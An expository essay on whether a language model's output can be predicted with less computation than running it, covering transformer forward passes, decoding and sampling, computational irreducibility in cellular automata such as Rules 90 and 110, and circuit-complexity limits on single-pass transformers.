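# Single forward passes, chains of thought and the limits of predicting a language model

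## What does a language model compute, and what would it mean to predict it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next, and it produces longer text by repeating this step. Nearly all models in use today are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The people who run a transformer can inspect every number in it, but they cannot tell at a glance what it will write. Several authors have argued that no way of predicting a model's output is much better than running the model.

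One argument that AI systems cannot be fully predicted rests on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to get its outcome with substantially less computation than running it takes. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, applied the idea to AI and concluded that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a system that uses the full power of computation. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, go further, arguing that any generally intelligent system must be computationally universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation, and that no outside observer can fully predict or control such a system. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the limited upside of interpretability*, argues that the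 most efficient way to predict a complex agent is to run it in its exact environment, and that data from inside the agent offer no shortcut.

Wolfram held, however, that the computation in most neural networks is too shallow to be irreducible, because the input only "ripples once through the system". ChatGPT also takes its own text back in as input. He suspected that this loop could in some formal sense carry out any computation, but he presumed that in practice ChatGPT did almost nothing but shallow computation. He was writing in March 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length in text. Whether the single pass or the loop makes a model hard to predict therefore depends on how the model is built.

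### From a prompt to a token

Before a language model processes the prompt "Seventeen plus twenty-five is", software splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the steps that follow as a chain of functions. The input layer replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers, each of which takes in and outputs one vector per token.

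Inside a layer, attention moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three matrices learned in training, which yields a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", it compares that position's query with the keys of all the tokens up to and including "is". The score for each comparison is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The position then receives the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. This can bring information about "seventeen" and "twenty-five" to the position where the model has to produce the answer. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry out this process in parallel. A small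 feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their results to the vector already at the position.

In a model that generates text, no position can use information from later positions. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

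This procedure uses the same number of layers however difficult the question is. *LLMs and computation complexity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with two fill-in-the-blank sentences that take the model the same amount of work, though one needs only a fact about the world and the other needs a long calculation. The post concludes that a model cannot complete the harder sentence, but this leaves out the possibility that the model writes intermediate steps first.

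A forward pass produces probabilities, and a separate decoding rule picks a token. Suppose three candidates, "42", "forty" and "equal", have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and everything else in the vocabulary scores too low to matter. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "forty" comes up in about a quarter of runs. A setting called the temperature divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "42" rises to 0.87, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* reports that a temperature of 0.8 seems to work best for essay-like text, but gives no theoretical reason for the figure, which comes from practice. Many systems also discard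 unlikely candidates before the draw.

Sampling usually relies on a fixed series of random-looking numbers that a computer derives from a starting number, the seed. If the next number in the series, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls below 0.67, the program picks "42"; if it falls between 0.67 and 0.91, the program picks "forty". Anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw exactly. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) therefore defines generation as a function that takes the prompt and the seed and returns the prompt followed by the model's output.

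Once the rule has picked a token, the program appends it to the input and runs the model again on the longer text, a process called autoregressive decoding. Kolaitis and Sengupta write it as one function applied repeatedly to a growing string, where each application needs the token from the one before. Choosing a different token early on changes the input to every later pass, so two runs that diverge at one word can end differently.

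In practice, even greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) describes a test in which the company Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions, which first diverged at about the 103rd token. Computers round the results of additions, so changing the order of the additions can slightly change the sum. The software that runs a model processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects that order. According to the company's analysis, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), the main cause of the variation is that the batch size changes with the load on the server. With software that keeps the order fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The variation therefore came from how the model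 was run, and engineers can remove it, though doing so has drawbacks.

A reasoning model runs the same loop for longer because its developers have trained it to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate tokens that it can read back, before it answers. The practice began with prompting. In 2022, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, a team at Google asked ordinary language models for step-by-step solutions and found that the models could then solve problems they couldn't solve before. The magazine compares this to adding two 20-digit numbers on paper, where a person works column by column and never has to see the whole sum at once. A single run of a reasoning model now takes thousands of forward passes, according to *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026). If a model has 60 layers and writes 5,000 tokens before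 its answer, the answer comes after 300,000 layers in sequence, compared with 60 for a one-pass answer.

### Total work and serial depth

Adding up layers in this way mixes two quantities that a predictor has to keep apart. Total work is the number of elementary operations a computation uses, however they are arranged. Serial depth is the length of the longest run of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, explain the difference with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles and one very hard puzzle may take the same number of steps in all. Ten people can share out the easy puzzles and finish sooner. They are of little help with the hard one, in which each blank depends on the blanks filled before it. (Sudoku on the usual nine-by-nine grid is only a parable here, since the theory concerns problems whose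 size can grow without limit.)

A sum of eight numbers shows that depth also depends on the method. To add 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 from left to right, a person computes 4, then 8, 9, 14, 23, 25 and 31. Each addition after the first needs the previous result, so the total work and the serial depth are both seven. Four people could instead add neighbouring pairs simultaneously to get 4, 5, 14 and 8. A second round gives 9 and 22, and a third gives 31. The work is still seven additions, but the depth is now three. For 1,024 numbers, both methods take 1,023 additions, but adding in pairs reduces the depth from 1,023 to ten.

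The pairwise method is a shortcut in serial depth, but it doesn't reduce the total work. Other shortcuts do. For example, someone adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can multiply 1,000 by 1,001 and halve the result, which avoids nearly all the additions. Anyone who claims that a process has no shortcut needs to specify which kind they mean, because the first is useful to people with many processors and little time, while those with a small budget need the second.

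A forward pass involves many computations but few sequential steps. With a 1,000-token prompt, each attention head in each layer makes about 500,000 comparisons between positions, and it can make them in parallel. Doubling the prompt to 2,000 tokens roughly quadruples the comparisons but adds no layers. Generating text adds sequential steps, because the pass for each new token ordinarily can't begin until the previous token has been generated.

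Theorists describe such computations with Boolean circuits. A circuit takes in bits, each 0 or 1, and passes them through gates that compute simple functions such as AND, OR and NOT. The wires never loop back. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A circuit that checks whether eight bits are all 1 can use seven two-input AND gates arranged like the pairwise sum, with a depth of three. If a gate may take any number of inputs, a single AND gate is enough and the depth is one, so theorists specify which gates are allowed when they state results about circuits. Since each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, they use a family of circuits, one for each input length, and study how size and depth grow as the input gets longer.

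The class P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta call PTIME, is the standard yardstick for total work. It contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is at most a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square or cube. Doubling the input's length makes a cubic method take eight times as long, which is tolerable, but a method whose steps double with every added bit soon becomes impractical. The restriction to yes-or-no problems is a minor limitation because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a choice among 2ⁿ options amounts to n yes-or-no questions. Seventeen such questions can therefore single out one token from a vocabulary of 131,072.

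### Four choices that define a prediction

The task of predicting a language model has four parts that can vary separately: the target, the predictor's knowledge, the predictor's budget and the accuracy required.

A prediction about a language model may target the probabilities for the next token, the exact transcript, the final answer, or some broad property of the output. A correct prediction of the transcript includes the answer, but many transcripts can end in the same answer, so one can predict the answer without predicting the wording. Broad properties include whether the answer is correct, whether the model will refuse a request and whether it will state a falsehood. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* separates these properties of a single run from properties of many runs, such as how consistently a model gives the same answer to a repeated question. A prediction can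 also just rule out some outcomes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calls an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability gives a safety guarantee when the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

A predictor's knowledge can range from everything to very little. The developer of a model has the weights (the numbers fixed in training), the prompt, the seed and control over the software. A customer usually has the prompt and a record of past outputs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* studies an observer in roughly the customer's position, who sees what an agent does but not the internal model of the world behind its decisions. Several internal models may fit the same record but lead to different decisions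 in a new setting. Such an observer can fail because they lack information, and more computing power would not help. Nor would it help someone who has the weights but not the seed. If the model samples, that person can at most work out the probability of each transcript. Irreducibility concerns predictors who have all the information and are limited only by the computation needed to use it.

The third choice is how much computation or time the predictor may use. A predictor with the weights, the prompt and the seed can always succeed by running the model, so the interesting question is whether another method can work with less total computation or in less time. Measuring how consistent a model is on one question by brute force takes dozens to hundreds of fresh runs. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* does this resampling once to label training examples, then trains a second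 model to estimate the same statistics from one observed run. Each new forecast takes far less computation than resampling, but it still needs one complete run of the original model. The method therefore saves computation when predicting the model's behaviour over many runs, but not when predicting the run it has to observe.

The last choice is how accurate the prediction must be, and on which inputs. Theorems about hard problems generally concern the worst case. Liu and colleagues caution that even if a problem needs long serial computation in general, a fast parallel method may handle most of the instances people meet, and an approximate answer may be good enough for practical use. But an approximation may not save any computation. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes a hypothetical algorithm whose result differs only slightly from the true state of a system,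 but which must still go through all its own earlier results to get there. Forecasts should also be compared with a simple baseline. If a model answers 90 per cent of a set of questions correctly, a rule that always forecasts "correct" will be right 90 per cent of the time without showing which answers to distrust.

Whether running a language model is the only way to predict it depends on these choices, as the prompt about seventeen and twenty-five shows. Anyone with a calculator can forecast that a competent model will answer 42, without the weights and with almost no computation. To forecast every word a reasoning model will write before it answers, the same person would need the weights, the decoding rule and the seed, and might find no method that takes less computation than running the model. The sources for the opening claim allow for this difference. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues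 deny that anyone can *fully* predict a universal system. Wolfram holds that every irreducible system has some features that people can predict, and *the limited upside of interpretability* says coarse models should give robust predictions of limited scope.

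## What is computational irreducibility, and what does it rule out?

Computational irreducibility comes from the study of cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states, and a fixed rule that repeatedly updates all the cells at once. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row, each holds 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. A rule's number is the list of its outputs for 111, 110, 101 and so on down to 000, read as a binary number. The outputs of Rule 110, for instance, are 01101110, which equals 110 in decimal.

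In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram recalls that he began studying cellular automata in the early 1980s, found it hard to get formulas for their behaviour, and had formulated the idea of irreducibility by 1984. *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (Wolfram, 1984) sorted the patterns they produce into four classes. Class 1 rules lead to a uniform row, class 2 rules to separate structures that stay put or repeat, class 3 rules to chaos, and class 4 rules to complicated local structures that sometimes last a long time. Wolfram conjectured that class 4 automata can carry out any computation and that only simulation can show what they will do. He still thought a simple algorithm might be enough to predict class 3, but in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) he expected most class 3 automata to be irreducible too.

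The 1985 paper also argues more generally that a shortcut requires a predictor whose computations are more sophisticated than those of the system it predicts. Wolfram expected that no physical system can compute anything a universal computer can't. On this argument, nothing can predict a system that is itself a universal computer faster than the system runs. But the argument has a gap, because universality concerns which computations a machine can carry out, not how quickly. If a universal computer adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time, a person who knows the formula can get the sum in fewer steps. Universality can at most show that some of the computations a system could run have no shortcut.

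In the book, Wolfram extended the claim with his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is universal, even when it starts from a simple state. Irreducibility should therefore be common. The principle is a conjecture, and Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, notes in *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022) that mathematicians have proved universality for only a few cellular automata.

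Wolfram describes an irreducible system as one that nobody can predict without going through "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". Tabatabaei Ghomi, who quotes the sentence without "almost", objects that Wolfram neither explains what "as many steps" means nor proves the claim. The objection is fair. One step of a cellular automaton updates a whole row, while one step of an ordinary computer may change a single number, so the number of steps depends on the machine. The sentence also leaves open whether the limit applies to total work or to serial depth, and whether it holds for a single starting row or only for a method that must work for every starting row.

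Irreducibility is easier to distinguish from other properties than to define. It differs from chaos, which, as Wolfram points out, makes prediction hard for people who don't know the starting conditions exactly. An irreducible process can also have an outcome with a short description. The rule, the starting row and the number of steps fully describe a million rows of Rule 110, even if nobody can compute the last row quickly.

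### Rule 90 and Rule 110

Rule 90 replaces each cell with the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. From a random starting row it produces rows that still look random, but there is an exact shortcut for computing them.

If five neighbouring cells hold the values a, b, c, d and e, then after one step of Rule 90 the second cell holds a XOR c and the fourth holds c XOR e. After two steps, the middle cell holds the exclusive-or of those two results, which is a XOR c XOR c XOR e. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so the two c's cancel and leave a XOR e. So two steps of Rule 90 are equivalent to one step of a rule that combines the cells two places to the left and right. The same cancellation works for the new rule, so four steps combine the cells four places away, and each further doubling of the number of steps doubles the distance. After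 1,024 steps, or ten doublings, each cell is the exclusive-or of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right.

To find that one cell by running the rule, a person needs two cells from the row before it, three from the row before that, and so on, which comes to 524,800 exclusive-or operations. The shortcut takes one. Other numbers of steps take more operations because they require several jumps, each a power of two in length. For example, 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. Each of these six jumps doubles the number of starting cells involved, so the result depends on 64 of them. The worst case in this range is 1,023 steps, which uses ten jumps and 1,024 starting cells. Even then, the shortcut takes 1,023 operations instead of 523,776, and combining the cells in pairs takes only ten rounds. Rule 90 therefore has a shortcut in both total work and serial depth.

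Wolfram gives similar examples for patterns that repeat or contain smaller copies of themselves. He built other cellular automata that take a cell's position as binary digits and compute its colour directly. They need about as many steps as there are digits, so 20 steps are enough to find a cell's colour after a million steps of the original automaton. According to Wolfram's notes, for two of the original automata, rules 60 and 188, it takes about log₂ t steps to find a cell's colour after t steps.

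These cases matter because much of the evidence for irreducibility is that a pattern looks complicated and nobody has found a shortcut. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses Rule 90 as his example of class 3, and reports Wolfram's claim that no predictive model exists for classes 3 and 4. That claim would be false for Rule 90. Wolfram had pointed out in 1984 that, with additive rules like this one, you can work out what any starting row produces by superposing the results from a few simple rows. An irregular appearance is therefore weak evidence that a process has no shortcut.

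In Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, as *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes. Starting from a single 1, the first rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Matthew Cook had earlier proved that this rule can emulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along an endless tape and reads and writes symbols according to a finite table. His method encodes the machine and its tape in the starting row, as a central pattern between two others that repeat forever to the left and right.

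Cook's proof relies on a simpler device, the cyclic tag system. It holds a string of symbols and a list of words that it uses in rotation. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was Y, adds the current word to the end. If the list is YYY, N and the string is Y, the string becomes YYY, then YYN, then YNYYY. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) shows how groups of gliders, which are small patterns that travel through the row, can represent the symbols and words. Cook's construction works only for a restricted class of cyclic tag systems, but that class includes a universal one.

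Rule 110's simulation of a Turing machine seemed at first to take exponentially longer than the machine itself. Cook reports that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that polynomial time is enough. Without their result, a shortcut for Rule 110 might only have removed the simulation's exponential slowdown.

### Formal versions of the claim

Tabatabaei Ghomi considers undecidability the reading closest to Wolfram's own. The halting problem asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, and no single algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The same limit applies to a universal automaton. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) points out that Rule 110 has no provision for halting. The undecidable question therefore has to be about some event in the pattern, such as whether a certain block of cells ever appears. Wolfram's 1985 example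 was whether a pattern in a cellular automaton eventually dies out. A simulation can settle whether it dies out within a given number of steps, but nobody can say in advance how many steps will be enough.

Undecidability applies only to questions without a time limit, because running the rule for a fixed number of steps always answers a question about those steps. Questions about a finite system are decidable even without a time limit, because the system must eventually repeat a state. A ring of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so a repeat could take about 10³⁰ steps, and the question may still be unanswerable in practice. The undecidability of the halting problem also doesn't rule out many separate algorithms that are each right about a broad range of cases.

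On another reading, a process is irreducible if no closed formula gives its outcome. Tabatabaei Ghomi attributes this reading to the mathematician Rudy Rucker and tests it with the example of a bacterial colony. The colony starts with one bacterium, each bacterium divides once per generation, and none dies. In each generation, Algorithm A adds one for every bacterium present, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions over n generations. Algorithm B doubles the total once per generation, so it takes n operations. Algorithm C computes 2ⁿ directly by repeated squaring, so the number of multiplications grows with the logarithm of n. For 30 generations, A needs 1,073,741,823 additions, B needs 30 doublings and C needs seven multiplications.

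Only C skips the generations in between, as a formula does. If C did not exist, the colony would be irreducible on Rucker's reading, but B would still predict the result of A with a tiny fraction of the work. A process with no formula may still be predictable, because there may be a step-by-step method that takes less work.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, by Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye, therefore uses time complexity, the rate at which the number of operations grows with n, ignoring constant factors. As Tabatabaei Ghomi presents their definition, a process must meet two conditions to be irreducible. First, no other method can have a lower time complexity. Second, every other method must go through a series of intermediate results, each of which a very short computation can turn into the corresponding result of the original process. If A and B were the only ways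 to count the bacteria, B would be irreducible in this sense. For some artificial problems, no program can meet the first condition, because there is always a much faster one. Wolfram mentions in a note that theorists discovered such computations in the mid-1960s.

The definition ignores constant factors because otherwise no cellular automaton like Rule 110 would count as irreducible. A lookup table can advance any of them several steps at once. Under Rule 110, a cell's value after two steps depends on five starting cells, so a table for two steps needs only 32 entries. A table for ten steps covers 21 cells and has 2,097,152 entries. Wolfram raises this point and answers that a rule which takes several steps at once is more complicated and may save no real effort, whereas true reducibility usually has a much more dramatic effect. Undecidability and the theorems about parallel computation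 don't depend on constant factors either. A tenfold saving may matter a great deal to someone who pays for computing time, but no version of irreducibility rules it out.

### What theorists have proved about shortcuts

Defining computational irreducibility doesn't show that any computation is irreducible. For total work, the best general guarantee is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. In its usual form, it concerns two time limits, f(n) and g(n), for inputs of length n. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) log f(n), and both are ordinary functions such as powers of n, then Turing machines can solve some yes-or-no problem within g(n) steps but not within f(n) steps. For example, they can solve some problem within n³ steps but not within n².

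The proof constructs such a problem using a machine D. D receives the description of another machine M, simulates M on that description for up to g(n) steps, and then gives the opposite answer. Suppose some faster machine M always gave the same answers as D within f(n) steps. Given a long enough version of its own description, M would finish before D stopped simulating it, so D would give the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. The logarithm in the theorem covers the extra time D needs to simulate another machine.

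Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine with polynomial overhead, so the theorem rules out the kind of shortcut that repetitive and nested patterns have. Wolfram points out that a request for the state after t steps needs only about log₂ t digits, so a simulation that follows all t steps takes exponentially longer than the request. A method whose running time grew only as a power of the request's length, whatever the starting pattern, cannot exist, because it would solve problems in polynomial time that the theorem shows to need exponential time.

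This result is weaker than Wolfram's claim that prediction takes almost as many steps as the process. The simulation slows a program down by some power of its running time, so the argument does not rule out a method that needs, say, only the square root of the number of steps. The theorem also concerns methods that work for every starting pattern, so it cannot show that one particular run has no shortcut. The problem in its proof is constructed only so that faster machines fail to solve it.

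Serial depth requires a different kind of result, P-completeness. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it by a fast parallel computation. "Fast" means that the depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length, while the number of gates stays polynomial. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20 and its cube is about 8,000. The prediction problem for Rule 110 is to find the value of a given cell after a given number of steps from a given starting row. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) credits Woods with proving that this problem is P-complete. A fast parallel method for solving it would therefore yield one for every problem in P.

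Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if circuits of that depth and size can solve it, using AND, OR and NOT gates together with majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1. They call all other problems inherently serial. Nobody has proved that any problem in P is inherently serial, but the paper adopts the widely held belief that some are. Its Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important machine learning tasks requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. The paper's candidates for inherently serial problems are the evolution of cellular automata, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decision-making and mathematical question answering. The case for moving bodies resembles the one for Rule 110, since Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that perfectly elastic billiard balls can carry out any computation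 as they bounce off walls and each other.

Liu and colleagues write that finding a cell in a later row of Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts. That is a stronger claim than P-completeness supports. A table of ten-step results, for example, lets a program skip nine out of every ten rows. Even if some problems in P are inherently serial, P-completeness rules out only parallel methods whose depth grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of steps. Rule 110 could still have a method whose depth grows as the square root, so that a million steps take a depth of a thousand. P-completeness also sets no minimum on total work. It gives good reason to think that extra processors can't make predicting Rule 110 drastically faster in general, which is a narrower claim than Wolfram's.

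### Exact and approximate prediction

After surveying these readings, Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility prevents only prediction for all cases, over unlimited time or at full precision. The restriction to all cases comes from the halting problem. To show the role of time, he describes an algorithm B′ that counts the bacteria with the same time complexity as B but more operations. For fewer than ten generations, even the exponential algorithm A finishes before B′. Time complexity determines which method is faster only when n is large enough, so an irreducible process may still be predictable over a short period. In his example, though, n is large enough by about the tenth generation, so "unlimited time" exaggerates how large n must be.

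His argument about precision starts from NP-hard problems, for which nobody has a method that is both exact and fast. One is finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. For 100 towns, he reports, a demon that used every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries to find the exact answer, but computer scientists have quick methods that get acceptably close. NP-hardness is a poor model for running a cellular automaton forwards, which takes only polynomial time if the number of steps is itself polynomial. It fits searches better, such as Wolfram's example of asking whether any starting row leads to a particular string of cells. That problem is in general NP-complete, and so NP-hard, when the automaton is universal.

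Coarse-graining bears more directly on Rule 110. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replaced blocks of neighbouring cells with single cells and looked for a simpler rule that described how the blocks change. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites their work as showing that even a class 4 rule such as Rule 110 can become a reducible one such as Rule 0. He concludes that irreducibility, however it is defined, disappears in a coarse-grained view. But Rule 0 turns every cell to 0 after one step, so predicting its behaviour is easy and gives almost no information. The usefulness of a coarse description depends on whether it keeps the feature the forecaster wants to know.

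Tabatabaei Ghomi's larger point is that prediction comes in degrees. He illustrates this with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced to judge weather forecasts. To calculate it, one takes the difference between the probability the forecaster gave each possible outcome and the result, counted as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. One squares these differences, adds them up for each forecast and averages the totals over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Over ten rainy days, someone who is right six times and always 60 per cent confident scores 0.48, while someone who makes the same calls with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.66. Successful scientific predictions also fall on a scale, and Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that a proof that nobody can predict a phenomenon perfectly doesn't make it unpredictable.

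Tabatabaei Ghomi uses this against the philosopher Mark Bedau's theory of emergence. An emergent property is a feature of a whole system that seems novel or unpredictable even to people who know all about its parts. Bedau proposed that a property is emergent if one can derive it only by simulating the system, and he relied on irreducibility to guarantee that no observer, however clever, could avoid the simulation. For example, one can calculate a pendulum's position from a formula without simulating its motion, but apparently not a pinball's. Tabatabaei Ghomi poses a dilemma for this account. If emergence means that nobody can predict a property perfectly, then every physical system has emergent properties, because noisy measurements make every real forecast imperfect. If an imperfect forecast counts as prediction, irreducibility no longer guarantees that a property is unpredictable, and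 how good a forecast has to be becomes a matter of choice.

In his later work, according to Tabatabaei Ghomi, Bedau accepts the demanding standard and discusses only accurate and complete derivation. The philosopher Philippe Huneman has a more promising answer, which requires both that the parts behave irreducibly and that stable, predictable regularities appear at a higher level. This makes coarse-graining part of the definition instead of an objection to it. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that the requirement about the parts excludes nothing in nature, and that any limit on how much coarse-graining to allow would be hard to justify. Paul Hovda tried to measure degrees of emergence by the amount of computation a derivation needs, but acknowledged that this amount may depend on the choice of formal language.

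The charge of triviality is much weaker for digital systems. Noise and limited measurement prevent exact prediction of a pinball machine, but a cellular automaton has an exact state that anyone can copy. Rule 90 can be forecast exactly 1,024 steps ahead with one operation, while no comparable method can work for every starting pattern of Rule 110. The demanding standard therefore separates some digital systems from others, and Bedau and Huneman could rely on it for such systems. It also applies to a language model whose software always performs the same additions in the same order.

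Accepting a less precise answer doesn't always make a question easier. Because Rule 110 is universal, a programmer can arrange for one cell, at a chosen step, to hold the answer to a yes-or-no problem. That cell is either 0 or 1, so a forecaster can't approximate its value. They can still accept being wrong some of the time, and irreducibility sets no general limit on how often they could be right.

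Two of Tabatabaei Ghomi's three conditions match the caveats of Liu and colleagues about worst cases and approximate answers. Liu and colleagues advise replacing an inherently serial problem with a coarser one where that still serves the purpose. Their example is that a computer can test in polynomial time whether a number is prime, while finding its factors remains hard. Wolfram allowed for this in 1985, when he ended his paper by noting that people may still find questions about irreducible systems that simpler computations can answer.

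## How much can one forward pass compute?

Wolfram thought that a single pass through a neural network was too shallow a computation to be irreducible. Circuit theory gives "shallow" an exact meaning. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length and the depth stays constant. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass.

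The precision condition limits the vector at each position to c log₂ n bits for an input of n tokens, where c is a constant. One position can therefore store the location of another, but not the whole input.

### Turning a transformer into a circuit

The proof replaces each part of the model with a small circuit. Most parts compute a function of only one or two vectors. An attention score, for example, depends on the vectors at two positions. With 1,024 tokens and c = 1, each vector has 10 bits, so the score depends on 20 bits. Any function of 20 bits has a circuit of depth three that works like a lookup table. NOT gates invert the input bits, one AND gate for each possible input outputs 1 only for that input, and one OR gate for each output bit combines the AND gates for the inputs that should make that bit 1. The table needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, AND gates, which is 1,024 squared. With 2,048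 tokens it needs 4,194,304, which is 2,048 squared, so its size grows only as a power of the number of tokens, n.

A lookup table can't handle the sums in attention, because they depend on all n positions and the table would have exponentially many entries, so the proof uses threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, and a majority gate is the case where k is just over half the number of inputs. If eight threshold gates read the same eight bits, with k running from 1 to 8, the number of gates that output 1 equals the number of 1s in the input, so the count takes a single step. It was already well known that circuits of such gates can add n numbers of n bits each in constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal scale the model's numbers up to integers, add them exactly, and then drop the lowest digits that no longer fit.

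A layer first computes the scores, which takes depth 3, and adds them up, which takes some constant depth s. It then uses the total to weight each position's vector, which takes depth 3, and adds the weighted vectors, which takes depth s. The feed-forward network and the remaining steps take another 3, so the whole layer has depth 9 + 2s. The input layer adds 3 more, so a model of L layers has depth 3 + L(9 + 2s). For 60 layers that is 543 + 120s, regardless of the prompt's length.

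A circuit family has a separate circuit for each input length, so its circuits could have answers built in that no program could compute. Merrill and Sabharwal rule this out by showing that a single program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any length. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) strengthens this result by replacing the limit on the program's memory with a stricter limit on its running time.

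The lookup tables work only if the vectors are short. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) uses arithmetic circuits instead and finds that transformers stay in TC0 even if the number of bits of precision grows as a polynomial in n. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply and divide long numbers, multiply n numbers together, and approximate the exponentials in softmax closely enough by adding up the terms of a series.

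TC0 contains a good deal of mathematics. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the prompt describes the circuit. These results concern what a transformer could compute with some choice of weights, and training may not find those weights. So a model that gets a long multiplication wrong in one pass may not have reached the theorem's limit.

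### What the bound excludes

Each excluded problem is complete for a class thought to be larger than TC0, which means that every other problem in that class can be translated into it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists several, including simulating finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Some automata are easy to simulate. For example, an automaton with two states can track whether it has read an even or an odd number of 1s, and a threshold circuit can get the same answer by counting them. But TC0 circuits cannot simulate every automaton unless TC0 equals NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n.

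Chiang's example of an NC1-complete problem is easier to picture. The task is to decide whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is true, as this one is. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer can't do this for every such formula in one pass, though it can check in one pass that the brackets match, however long the formula is.

Directed graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a set of one-way roads leads from one town to another. It is complete for NL, the class of problems that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve if it may guess at each step and only one series of guesses has to succeed. A single forward pass cannot solve it unless TC0 equals NL.

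A single forward pass cannot solve P-complete problems unless TC0 equals P. One such problem is Horn-clause satisfiability, which asks whether a set of facts, prohibitions and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" can all hold together. The obvious method starts from the facts and applies the rules until nothing new follows, and each rule may depend on the conclusion of the one before. Predicting Rule 110 is also P-complete.

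These exclusions are not certain because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, nobody has proved that TC0 differs even from P, although most theorists believe it does. The exclusions also apply only to exact solutions for inputs of every length, so a transformer may still solve short instances, or most instances. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper cites tests in which GPT-4 did worse on problems that needed more sequential steps. That fits the theory, but a model can do badly on such problems for other reasons. The bound also applies only to a model that answers without a chain of thought, since under the same assumptions a long enough chain lets a transformer solve problems outside TC0.

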